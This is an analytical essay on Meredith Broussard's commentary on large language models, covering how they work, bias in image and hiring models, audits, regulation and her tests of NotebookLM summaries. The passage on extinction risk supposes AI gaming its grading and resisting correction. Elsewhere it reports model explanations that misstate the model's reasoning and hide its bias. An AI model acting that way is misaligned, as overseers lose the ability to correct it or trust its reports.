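# Meredith Broussard on generative AI and large language models

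## Who Broussard is and how she explains large language models

Meredith Broussard is a data journalist and a professor at New York University (NYU) who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and the ways it fails people. Since early 2023, much of her public commentary has been about generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in existing material. Her usual example is the large language model (LLM), a system built from very large amounts of text. The models behind ChatGPT are LLMs.

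Broussard came to the subject as a programmer. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI* (2025), she recounts studying computer science and English literature, working on AI in the telecom industry in the 1990s and leaving for journalism around 2000. Her NYU profile page, *Meredith Broussard*, lists jobs as a software developer at AT&T Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab and as features editor at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. She has also built AI tools for reporters, including one for a story on textbook shortages in Philadelphia schools and another, Bailiwick, that held 94.2 million campaign-finance records by January 2017. Both adapted the expert system, an older design in which programmers write down a specialist's knowledge as rules. Her book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) won the Sally Hacker Prize, and the Society for the History of Technology's citation (2019) praised its history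 of the gap between AI's promises and its reality. *More than a Glitch* (2023) is about race, gender and ability bias in technology.

### Technochauvinism and the two kinds of AI

The 2018 book introduced *technochauvinism*, Broussard's word for the assumption that technological solutions are better than other solutions. She wants people to choose whichever tool suits the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes, in an example from the thesis, a book held by a child on a parent's lap. By the time of the thesis, Google Scholar showed 375 publications that used the word.

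The same book separates narrow AI from general AI. General AI is the Hollywood version, such as a robot butler or a machine that becomes sentient and takes over the government. Narrow AI consists of mathematical systems for particular tasks, and Broussard considers it the only kind that exists. Her example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a professional player at the board game Go. A review published by the American Library Association, also titled *Artificial Unintelligence*, describes her reasoning that people supplied the training data and the algorithms, and the program used them to predict good moves without thinking.

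Broussard misuses one term in this part of the book. She writes that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI. The philosopher John Haugeland coined that name in 1985 for symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to explicit rules. The University of Toronto uses it in the same sense in a notice of a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, which places GOFAI in the first wave of AI and machine learning in the second. The term therefore refers to a method rather than to the goal of general AI. Some pioneers expected the method to achieve that goal, which may explain the confusion. But Broussard's own rule-based reporting tools, which are much closer to GOFAI than ChatGPT is, are not general AI.

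The slip matters mainly because it points to a looseness in the contrast itself. Broussard uses "general AI" to mean a wide range of abilities together with consciousness and a human-like mind, but a system might have the abilities without the rest. LLMs fit poorly into her scheme because they can translate a letter, write a computer program and work on a theorem with the same set of internal numbers, and none of this shows whether they have experiences.

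### Data, model, output

In an April 2023 Marketplace interview, *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says*, Broussard described making an LLM by taking a large body of data, feeding it into a computer and telling the computer to make a model. The model represents the mathematical patterns in the data and can reproduce them or make similar new ones. Two months later, in The Markup's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, she added that the training data often comes from the internet, and that the model can be used to generate language or images and to make decisions or predictions.

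She gave a fuller version in March 2023 on Jonathan Van Ness's podcast *Getting Curious*. In that episode, Earwolf's *How Smart Is AI?* (2023), she explains that ChatGPT predicts what the next word in a sentence should be, and that enough repetitions yield coherent sentences. She also puts its size at 176 billion parameters and its training data at 570 gigabytes. Van Ness, startled by the first figure, asked whether somebody had typed in 176 billion things. Nobody had. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and the training process sets its value automatically. (OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT descended, is 175 billion.)

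The thesis gives the technical name, next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. Broussard describes the model there as choosing the most statistically likely next token in a sequence. That description is nearly right, and some simple arithmetic shows where it is inaccurate.

### The arithmetic of the next token

At each step an LLM computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the quantity

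p(next token | all previous tokens)

where the vertical bar means "given". The model first produces a raw score for each candidate. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the text so far is "To keep the rain out, a birdhouse needs a", and suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens.

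| Candidate | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| roof | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| door | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| perch | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The software around the model usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. "Door" would come up about one time in four. Developers can make the odds more or less even with a setting called temperature. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles every score and raises the probability of "roof" to about 0.87. The model's output fits the description in Broussard's thesis only at the extreme setting, where the software always takes the top candidate.

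The instruction "make me a model" is shorthand for training, which uses the same probabilities. The training program presents a passage of real text, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability. If the real text continued with "roof", the penalty is about 0.41; if it continued with "door", about 1.41. The program then slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the penalty and moves on to more text.

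"All previous tokens", the phrase after the bar, covers the user's question, any document the user has uploaded and everything the model has written so far. The probability of the next token given all this text is different from how common a phrase is on the internet. A phrase that almost nobody has ever written can still be the most likely continuation of a text that has just used it twice.

### Post-training, reasoning and tools

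A model trained only on raw text continues documents, so if it is given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model answers and solves problems. First they train it on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. OpenAI was doing this before ChatGPT existed. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

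Broussard gives this stage a small part in her explanation, where it tidies what the model would have written anyway. On the podcast she describes a censor that checks ChatGPT's output against a dataset of toxic language, and in the thesis she traces the repetitive layout of some AI-written summaries to "the reinforcement learning part of the development process".

It has since come to do much more. When software can check the answer to a problem, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers can let the model make many attempts and reinforce the successful ones. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the Chinese laboratory, did this in *DeepSeek-R1* with a model that had previously learned only to predict text, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its first-try accuracy on the problems of a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model still produces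 one token at a time, but this experiment trained it on whether its answers were correct, which Broussard's phrase about new patterns that look like the old ones does not cover.

Models trained this way write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps become part of "all previous tokens", so each step can build on the last, and a longer chain allows more computation than a single prediction does. The model can also use tools by writing a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

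### "Frozen in time"

One of Broussard's best-known claims, which she made to The Markup in a June 2023 interview, is that LLMs are "frozen in time". Developers must choose an endpoint for a model's training data, now usually called the training cutoff, because training takes too much time and energy to repeat whenever the internet changes. Broussard said that, to the best of her knowledge, the cutoff for the free version of ChatGPT was September 2021. She said that instructions for building a birdhouse would not have changed much since then, but attitudes to race, gender and disability had, and that people who depend on old knowledge will not achieve social progress.

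The Markup's editor inserted a note in this answer saying that OpenAI had announced that paying users would get up-to-date information through Microsoft's search engine Bing, with free users to follow. Broussard knew of the connection, having told Van Ness in March that OpenAI was embedding its technology in Bing. The claim therefore needed a qualification on the day it appeared. An ordinary conversation does leave the model's parameters unchanged, but the product can place this morning's news in the context window, the text a model can take into account while answering. Broussard's thesis describes what happens to new material in two ways. At one point she speaks of uploading a book as a way to "re-train a smaller model", but a few pages later she explains, correctly, that the upload fills the context window.

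Her worry about outdated attitudes holds up better than her point about outdated facts. A model can use search to find out who won an election last week. Searching does much less to change the phrasing habits and default assumptions it learned from older text, which remain until the developer retrains it. Developers now retrain models often, which shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

### What "just math" means

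Broussard's most repeated sentence is "AI is just math", but she does not always use it to make the same point. She uses it in Marketplace to argue that people should not imagine Hollywood scenarios are coming true, because real AI consists of machine-learning models fed data about the past. In the thesis, she denies on similar grounds that AI is an existential threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI so much* (2023), she uses it to argue that AI is applied too widely, since computers are very good at mathematical problems but poor at social ones, and that not everything in the world should be "governed by math".

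Both have a political purpose. Broussard told The Markup that many people who make technology like to present it as mysterious and powerful, which she regards as gatekeeping and a way to get customers to spend more. People who feel that an unknowable force has decided against them do not object, but if they know that a bank or a welfare office used a statistical model, they may ask what data went into it and whether anyone tested it for bias. She dislikes the phrase "black box" for the same reason, calling it a convenient abstraction for avoiding long conversations about math. She told MIT Technology Review that, as a reporter, she tries to distinguish what is unknown in the world from what is unknown only to her.

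That is a good rule, but it weakens her argument when applied to LLMs. The training procedure is known, and outsiders can test a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs, as she recommends. But how billions of parameters combine to produce a particular answer is largely unknown, even to the developers, who did not set those numbers by hand. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to find out what they do.

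The "just" in "just math" is harder to defend than the "math", because describing a system as math doesn't establish what it can do. Weather forecasts are math too, but that doesn't tell us how far ahead they are reliable. According to the American Library Association's review, the book argues that technology must have limits because all computing is mathematical and math has limits. Math does have proven limits, but none of them marks a boundary between arithmetic and social life. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, reports a more careful version, in which computation works best where the problem, the situation and the parameters are all well defined, so it can park a car but does not scale up to driving one. This version, at least, can be tested, and the record on driving is mixed. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities,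 though it operates within areas that it has chosen and mapped.

### From the mechanism to its limits

Many critics infer what LLMs cannot do directly from how they work. On the podcast CAPTivated, the scholar Alice Marwick says that all they do is "predict the next word in a sentence", and she sees no evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence. Aggarwal's review opens with Google Translate producing "dead bathroom", an error she attributes to the software not understanding what it translates.

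The most developed argument of this kind is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, a paper Broussard urged The Markup's readers to study. The paper argues, roughly, that a language model's training data contains only linguistic form (strings of words), while meaning connects form to something outside it, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate. On this account, a model trained only on form can learn which strings tend to go together but has no access to what they are about, so when its output seems to make sense, the reader has supplied the meaning.

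Much depends on the third step. Training improves a model's predictions without restricting how the model makes them. If the best way to predict text about cities is to represent which state each city is in, training may produce that representation, and experiments can test whether it has. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet. Candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before it wrote the first word of the second line, and when the researchers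 suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line with a different ending.

These interventions are hard to reconcile with the view that the model only strings together words that often occur side by side. But Anthropic was studying its own model, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model's explanation of an addition described carrying the one, although its internal computation had worked differently. Nor do the results show that the model means anything by its words in the way a speaker does, so they can't settle the part of the parrots argument that concerns communicative intent.

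Bender has since broadened her criticism. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing label since it first appeared, in a 1956 funding proposal for a summer project. She argues that protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation software and LLMs are separate, purpose-built systems, and that grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also objects that researchers have treated large datasets and collections of test tasks as proxies for general ability, and have made unsupported claims on that basis. Her warning about the label is sound, since success at protein folding is not evidence of what a chatbot can do. But "purpose-built" is a much weaker description of LLMs, because translation, which once needed its own software, is now one of many things a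 single model does on request.

The mathematics of 2026 answers the objection about test tasks more directly, because the answer to an open problem cannot have leaked into the training data. In November, an AI system at OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the size takes eight times the work with the schoolbook method, which has an exponent of 3, and a little under five times the work at 9/4. Decades of human effort had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many specialists expected it to end at 2, which the proof rules out. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers,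 in the same month.

A defender of the pattern argument can reply that such proofs recombine techniques from the existing literature, and perhaps they do, as most human proofs do. If so, recombining old patterns can produce results that no person had reached, including one that contradicted what much of the field believed. Saying that a model only learns patterns therefore no longer tells us the limits of what it can do.

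This does not weaken Broussard's other contrast, between mathematical and social problems. She has said all along that computers are good at mathematical problems, and a theorem is the most favourable case because the question is exact and a machine can check the answer. Whether a court should grant someone parole is a different sort of question, because people disagree about what a right answer would be, and the records may also be wrong.

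Her warning about truth does follow from the mechanism. Training on raw text favours probable continuations, and a false sentence can be very probable. Post-training can make errors rarer but can't ensure that any particular answer is correct, so she was right to tell Marketplace that none of the output is "guaranteed to be true". Mathematicians can rely on the figure of 9/4 because Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, has confirmed it, but ordinary chatbot answers don't get this kind of check.

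## Bias in the training data and the harms she puts first

A model that learns which words are probable also learns who tends to appear in which role. Much of Broussard's case against trusting generative AI is based on this point, and she developed the argument in her work on older systems such as mortgage software and police databases.

### From an unequal world to a biased output

In *Bias between the zeroes and ones*, a 2023 newspaper interview, Corbyn asked Broussard whether more representative data would solve the problem. Broussard said that mortgage-approval algorithms in the United States have been 40% to 80% more likely to turn down borrowers of colour than white borrowers. She explained that the algorithms learned from records of who had received mortgages before, and that American lenders have a long history of discrimination. Better data can't fix such a system, she said, "because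 there isn't better data".

In getAbstract's *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, Broussard points out that crime statistics are really records of arrests. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the software predicts more crime there and the department sends more patrols. Unlike a lender's files, which may accurately describe unfair decisions, arrest records are a poor description of crime.

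Training LLMs on text from the internet adds another source of bias. Broussard asked readers of The Markup to consider who has been "bullied off the internet". The dominant voices online are rarely women or people of color, she said, so it is "easy to predict what kind of voice will come out" of a model. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrots paper, still makes the same point. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she says the internet "represents hegemonic views" and calls Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male".

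Broussard also worries about knowledge that isn't posted or preserved online. She fears that people who believe an LLM contains the whole internet will have a very narrow idea of what counts as knowledge. This gap is harder to close than an imbalance in the training data. Developers can give more weight to text that is under-represented in the data, but reweighting can't add letters that nobody has scanned, and a chatbot's web search can't find them either.

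Her practical conclusion is to presume bias. In *How to Investigate an Algorithm* (2023), Broussard writes that her "animating principle" comes from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who holds that technology discriminates by default. An organisation that uses a system should therefore have to show that the system is fair, rather than wait for someone to prove that it isn't. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to test, but testers still have to find out which group loses and by how much.

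### The pictures of CEOs

Her main example from generative AI is an image generator that produced mostly men when researchers asked it for a "CEO". In *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias*, an April 2023 interview with Undark, she mentions an article about these researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Their research was very probably *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), published the month before.

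They tested DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts asked for a "photo portrait" of someone in one of 150 occupations, either alone or with one of 20 adjectives, and each system drew ten pictures per prompt, or 31,500 per system. Because invented faces have no recorded gender or ethnicity, the researchers also generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that varied both. A second model turned every picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped the reference pictures whose numbers were similar. The researchers then assigned each occupation picture to the nearest group.

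More than 97% of DALL-E 2's CEO pictures fell into a single group. That group's reference pictures came mostly from prompts for white people and men, and almost none came from prompts containing "woman". In the US workforce at the time, 29.1% of chief executives were women. Across all three systems, the share of pictures in male-associated groups also varied with the adjective in the prompt, from 54% with "compassionate" to 78% with "unreasonable".

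In the final version of the study, Luccioni and colleagues sorted 146 occupations into five bands by the share of workers who are women. The table compares that share with the percentage of pictures that fell into female-associated groups.

| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second band | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
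| Middle band | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth band | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

A reader commenting on the Undark interview objected that an AI that draws mostly male CEOs is only mirroring reality. These systems underrepresented women compared with reality, DALL-E 2 by a much wider margin. The grouping method may miss some pictures of women, but a cruder check also found a gap. When a captioning program described DALL-E 2's pictures, only 20% of the captions that mentioned a gender mentioned a woman, compared with 47% women across the same occupations in reality.

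Broussard's explanation, that data represent "the world as it is", does not account for this exaggeration. The puzzle in *The Bias Amplification Paradox*, which compares Stable Diffusion's pictures with its public training set, is why a model trained to fit its data would amplify a bias instead of matching it. Two possible causes are the developer's choices of generation settings and of how to filter the training data. Suppose a model had learned that 71% of CEOs are men. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, it would produce a man about 86% of the time. Guidance, a comparable setting in image generators, ties a picture more closely to the prompt and reduces variety. On filtering, Luccioni and colleagues note that when OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, it found that this had amplified bias and had to add a correction.

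### "No way of getting away from it"

Broussard told Undark that biased inputs give biased outputs and that "there's no way of getting away from it", because the world is imperfect. She is right if she means that every large body of data reflects the history that produced it, but the evidence contradicts any claim that developers cannot remove a particular bias from a system's output.

Luccioni and colleagues tested eleven more image systems, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their output varied with the further training each had received. *BiasIG* (2026) covers eight open image models, the newest from 2024. All but the oldest were fairly balanced between the sexes but still did badly on racial diversity, so developers have made much less progress on racial bias than on gender bias.

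Broussard also gives the example of kidney function, which doctors long estimated with a formula that raised the result for Black patients, on the false belief that they have more muscle. A widely used version multiplied their result by 1.159. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 received a score of about 21, just too high to join the waiting list for a donor kidney, which required a score of 20 or lower. Broussard told getAbstract that racism of this sort becomes "almost impossible to eradicate" once it is in a technological system, but she was pleased to report that the profession had dropped the multiplier while her book was in copy-editing. The profession could remove this bias because it was an explicit part of the formula. An LLM has no line of code marked "race" to delete, but researchers have found something close to one.

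### Hiring decisions

Job applications make a good test because a researcher can change the name on a CV and nothing else. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with American employers in the early 2000s, and CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A model that only reproduced old patterns should also favour white candidates.

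Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite. They had commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whom to interview, and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. In a bare setting, the instructions kept the gap between groups close to zero. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men.

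Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models reasoned first, and returned when they were also told to select only the top 10%. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender flipped the decision on 63 CVs, and none of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

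Post-training is an obvious possible cause, since developers have tried to suppress prejudice against minorities and may have overcorrected, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers did test whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, which persisted after they removed that language. Other hiring studies they review found smaller gaps of 1% to 2%, and some found bias against disabled candidates.

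This is a problem for Broussard's explanation of how training data biases a model's output. She thought it was easy to predict what kind of voice a model would produce, but the natural prediction was wrong for these models and this task. The direction of the bias in the data is not a reliable guide to its direction in the output. Her advice still holds, because an applicant who loses an interview over a name has suffered discrimination whichever group the bias favors, and only testing would uncover it.

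Karvonen and Marks also removed most of the gap. As a model reads a CV, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, **v**. The researchers compared the average states for Black and white candidates and found the direction, **u**, that separates them. They then replaced every state with

**v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**

where **v**·**u** is the state's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, every state moves to 2, and the rest of its content stays as it was. They did the same for gender. In the open models, whose internals outsiders can alter, the gap typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method also worked on CVs that hinted at race only through an alumni group at a historically Black college,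 a clue that deleting names would miss.

A developer can therefore avoid a particular bias if somebody has identified it. This experiment covered two races and two genders, but not age or disability. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so its figures describe the systems of 2025.

### Audits and the choice of a fairness measure

Broussard is most optimistic about algorithmic audits as a remedy, because their purpose is to find bias. Auditors inside an organisation can inspect the code and training data. Outsiders, who are often journalists, lawyers or watchdog groups, have to vary the inputs and compare the outputs. In her essay on auditing, Broussard says the auditing firm ORCAA begins by asking what it would mean for the algorithm to work, and how it could fail and for whom. Auditors then list combinations of race, gender and ability, because a system that works for women on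 average may still fail darker-skinned women. They also have to repeat the tests, since the world changes and models decay. Broussard has a stake in the method, having consulted for ORCAA and helped it build Pilot, a platform for continuous automated audits.

The essay opens with the case of a student, Sujin Kim. The testing company ETS withheld her graduate-school exam scores over a problem with her identity photo. Kim suspected that her face had been out of the frame, while Broussard suspected racism in the facial recognition software. Broussard cites a US government study in which such software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and East Asian faces than white ones. But that range is for false matches, where software takes two people for the same person. If the software caused Kim's problem, it failed to match her with herself. Broussard allows that both explanations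 are plausible, but deciding between them would take a test on many faces rather than one person's experience.

Auditors must also choose what to measure. Broussard counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and calls them mutually exclusive. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one town are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A perfectly accurate screen accepts 50 from the first town and 20 from the second. To accept 35 from each, the employer would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and accept 15 unqualified people from the second. Equal accuracy and equal acceptance rates conflict here, but they wouldn't if both towns had the same number of qualified applicants, so "mutually exclusive" is too strong. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares LLMs with a specialised hiring model and concludes that a well-designed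 model can be both fair and accurate. That is compatible with the conflict in the example, because a mediocre screen can still be made both fairer and more accurate.

Broussard is frank about audits that went wrong. New York City set up a task force to oversee its algorithms but, according to one member, never gave it the data. In Los Angeles, the inspector general said a predictive policing system was too complicated to audit. Broussard attributes this to ignorance of how such audits work. She is less careful when she tells Undark that anyone who knows the inputs and outputs "can figure out what is on the inside". Karvonen and Marks could show from outputs alone that names changed decisions, but not why. An auditor who had used only the bare setting from their study would have passed every model.

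### Rules that depend on the use

Broussard thinks the rules for AI should depend on how it is used. She told Marketplace that she isn't too worried about facial recognition that unlocks a phone, because the owner can enter a passcode if it fails. She worries more about police using it on live video, because the software misidentifies people with dark skin more often and can lead to false arrests. She discusses Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after software partly matched his driver's licence photo to grainy footage of a theft. Williams was innocent and spent a night in jail.

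Broussard would still object to how police use the software if it were more accurate. She told getAbstract that more varied training data would improve it but would not change how police use it against poorer communities and communities of color. Even an accurate match can lead to an outdated record. She told MIT Technology Review that people tend to leave gangs as they get older, but when she looked into it, she found no requirement to remove them from the local police gang database.

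Her model for such rules was the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when she praised it in 2023. It became law in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. It does not class using facial recognition to unlock a phone as high-risk. The search that led to Williams's arrest used recorded footage. The Act classes such searches as high-risk instead of banning them, and puts software that screens job applicants in the same category. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027.

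LLMs are hard to classify by use because the same model can power both a recipe app and a CV-screening tool. The Act therefore places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic risks", which include the loss of human control over AI under the EU's code of practice.

### Present harms and extinction

Broussard thinks people should pay less attention to existential dangers from AI. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When The Markup asked her about it the next month, she said the conversation should centre on "real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". Her examples included a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam that, by her account,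 did nothing but pick out recent immigrants, and health sensors that work less well on darker skin. In her 2025 thesis she went further and denied that AI is an existential threat.

Believing that present harms deserve the most attention is compatible with thinking that AI might kill everyone. Broussard argues separately against that possibility, saying that real AI is math, unlike the AI in films. But the case for serious risk does not depend on AI becoming conscious. Training rewards a model for high scores, which it can learn to get by gaming the grading instead of helping people. A much more capable system that did this might resist attempts to correct it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the 2023 statement, has warned that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

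AI systems that game tests could take over only if several other things were also true, and each is open to dispute: much more capable systems would have to keep gaming tests, people would have to give them enough power to do great damage, and safeguards would have to fail. Someone who rejects the conclusion should say which of these is wrong. Saying "AI is just math" doesn't do that, because an optimiser that games its tests is also math.

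Broussard has a better argument about attention. Legislators and reporters have limited time, and companies may prefer a debate about distant catastrophe to questions about the welfare software they sell today. Victims of present harms also have a claim on help that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. These points would justify putting a good deal of effort into audits even if the risk of extinction were large, but they aren't evidence about how large that risk is.

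The two kinds of work also overlap more than the quarrel suggests. The hiring models treated candidates equally in simple tests but unequally in realistic ones, and their written reasoning did not reveal the difference. An auditor looking for a model that would resist human control faces the same two problems.

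## Accuracy and quality of the output: two tests

In 2023 Broussard told Marketplace that nothing LLMs write is guaranteed to be true, and in her thesis she adds that such models "produce mediocrity, not excellence". The first claim is true, but it leaves open how often their answers are bad. Broussard ran two tests in 2024 that give a better idea, one on summaries of her own book and the other on questions about an election.

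### Thirteen summaries of one book

On 8 October 2024, Broussard uploaded her book *Artificial Unintelligence* to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about a user's documents and ran on Gemini 1.5 at the time. She typed "summarize chapter X" for the introduction and each of the twelve chapters. She chose this book because she knew that a dataset commonly used to train AI systems included it without her permission, and she expected a model to summarise a text better if it had been trained on it.

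A model usually retains the gist of a book from training, and perhaps some famous passages, but uploading the book can put its exact words in the context window. The upload should therefore have affected the summaries far more than the training did. Some products insert the whole document into the context window, while others search it for relevant passages and insert only those.

Broussard found the first two summaries close to adequate. She objected to a closing line about a future in which technology enhances "rather than threatens" our lives, because she doubts she has ever used that phrasing. She also wanted a summary of the introduction to mention technochauvinism early and to lay out the book's three parts. The summary did omit the three parts, but its heading was "Challenging Techno-Chauvinism" and its first sentence came close to her own definition of the word.

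The first plain error in NotebookLM's summary was in chapter 1. Broussard's book describes a kindergarten class that counts all the pockets in the room every week. The children are still learning to count, so the total is always a bit off, and she uses this to argue that every dataset contains mistakes. The summary instead mentioned "the varying pocket money collected by kindergarteners" as an example of social factors influencing data.

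### Why "money"?

Broussard's explanation is that LLMs choose words that are "popular, not good". She looked up her phrase on Google Trends and found that people search for "pocket money" far more often than "pocket data". She concluded that the model had picked the word most likely to follow "pocket" in its training data.

Google Trends measures what people type into a search engine, which is only a rough guide to the text that models learn from. "Pocket money" is very likely the more common phrase in that text too, so the weaker part of her argument is the step from the phrase's popularity to the model's output. The model was predicting from the whole context window, including whatever the software had inserted from her book, and not from "pocket" alone. If general popularity determined the output, the summaries could hardly have given the correct name of "Pizzafy", a pizza-calculating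 app that Broussard's team invented during a hackathon on a bus.

A phrase's popularity can affect the output without deciding it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "money" follows "pocket" a thousand times as often as "data" does in ordinary text, and that having the book in the context window multiplies the odds of "data" by ten thousand. "Data" is then ten times as likely as "money", but "money" still comes up about once in eleven times. On this account, Broussard was right that familiar phrases influence the output, and the same request might have produced the right answer on another attempt.

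The earlier part of the sentence may also have led the model to the mistake. The model was writing about how social factors shape data, and pocket money that varies from child to child illustrates that better than a miscount does. Broussard asked for each summary only once, so her test cannot distinguish between these explanations. She could have repeated the request twenty times, or changed the pockets to buttons in the uploaded file and checked whether the summary still mentioned money.

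### Footnotes and missing pages

Most of the summaries had footnotes that linked to the book, but when Broussard clicked on them, they took her to unrelated passages. She calls these footnotes hallucinations, the usual word for false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. This fault is worse than the claim about pocket money, because a reader who doubted that claim would have used a footnote to check it. A user can't tell whether the model made up the links or the surrounding software attached them to the wrong passages.

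Broussard then told NotebookLM to critique the book. The reply began with a caveat that the "source excerpts" did not cover all of it. She considers this obviously wrong, since she had uploaded the entire text, and suggests it was either a hallucination or a design choice to help Google avoid accusations of copyright infringement. But if the software had passed only selected passages to the model, the word "excerpts" was accurate.

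The summary of chapter 10 offers some support for this. It states that the sources do not describe what happened to Pizzafy, although Broussard writes of her software in the introduction that "its demise is instructive". Either the relevant pages never reached the context window or the model missed them. The summary apparently did not draw on the whole book, although someone who uploads one will naturally assume that it does.

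### "Mediocrity, not excellence"

The summaries bored Broussard. She found the language flat and the layout repetitive, with bold headings, bullet points and final paragraphs that began "Overall, Chapter X". Four of the thirteen summaries ended that way, and two more ended with paragraphs that began "In essence" or "In conclusion". The summaries filled ten manuscript pages in total, whereas the passage on chapters 5 to 10 in her own introduction is 1,153 words. The product had added all the bold text, but when she pressed a button marked "Critique", it recommended using less.

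Broussard was pleased that an overall summary referred to her as "they", whereas machine summaries and translations of her work usually refer to her as a man. She wondered whether the developers had built in a rule about pronouns. If they had, the product did not apply it consistently, because several chapter summaries had already used "she".

This test covered one product and one book, and Broussard was the only judge, comparing the results with her own prose. "Obviously, I prefer my own work because I'm the one who wrote it," she writes. Anyone with the book can confirm the point about pocket money, but her report of being bored is harder to check. Scores from readers who didn't know who had written each set of summaries would have been better evidence.

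She also didn't specify a length, style or audience, although she remarks that generative AI has to be told whom it is writing for. The bullet points were therefore defaults that another sentence of instruction might have removed. Her point about word choice is more interesting. She wrote about "pocket data collectors" because the phrase struck her as absurd and delightful, and a system that favours familiar phrases will tend to replace unusual ones. That is a good reason to expect bland summaries, but it doesn't establish that LLMs can produce only mediocre work. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 are clear counterexamples.

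### Election questions in 2024

Broussard's other test took far more work. In spring 2024, she and three staff members of Proof News, an investigative start-up, had her 22 data-journalism students test five major chatbots on the coming US presidential election. The 26 people spent 320 hours on it, not counting time spent developing the software and method. They concluded that the chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time. The thesis describes the test in one paragraph and doesn't name the chatbots or list the questions, so the result is hard to assess.

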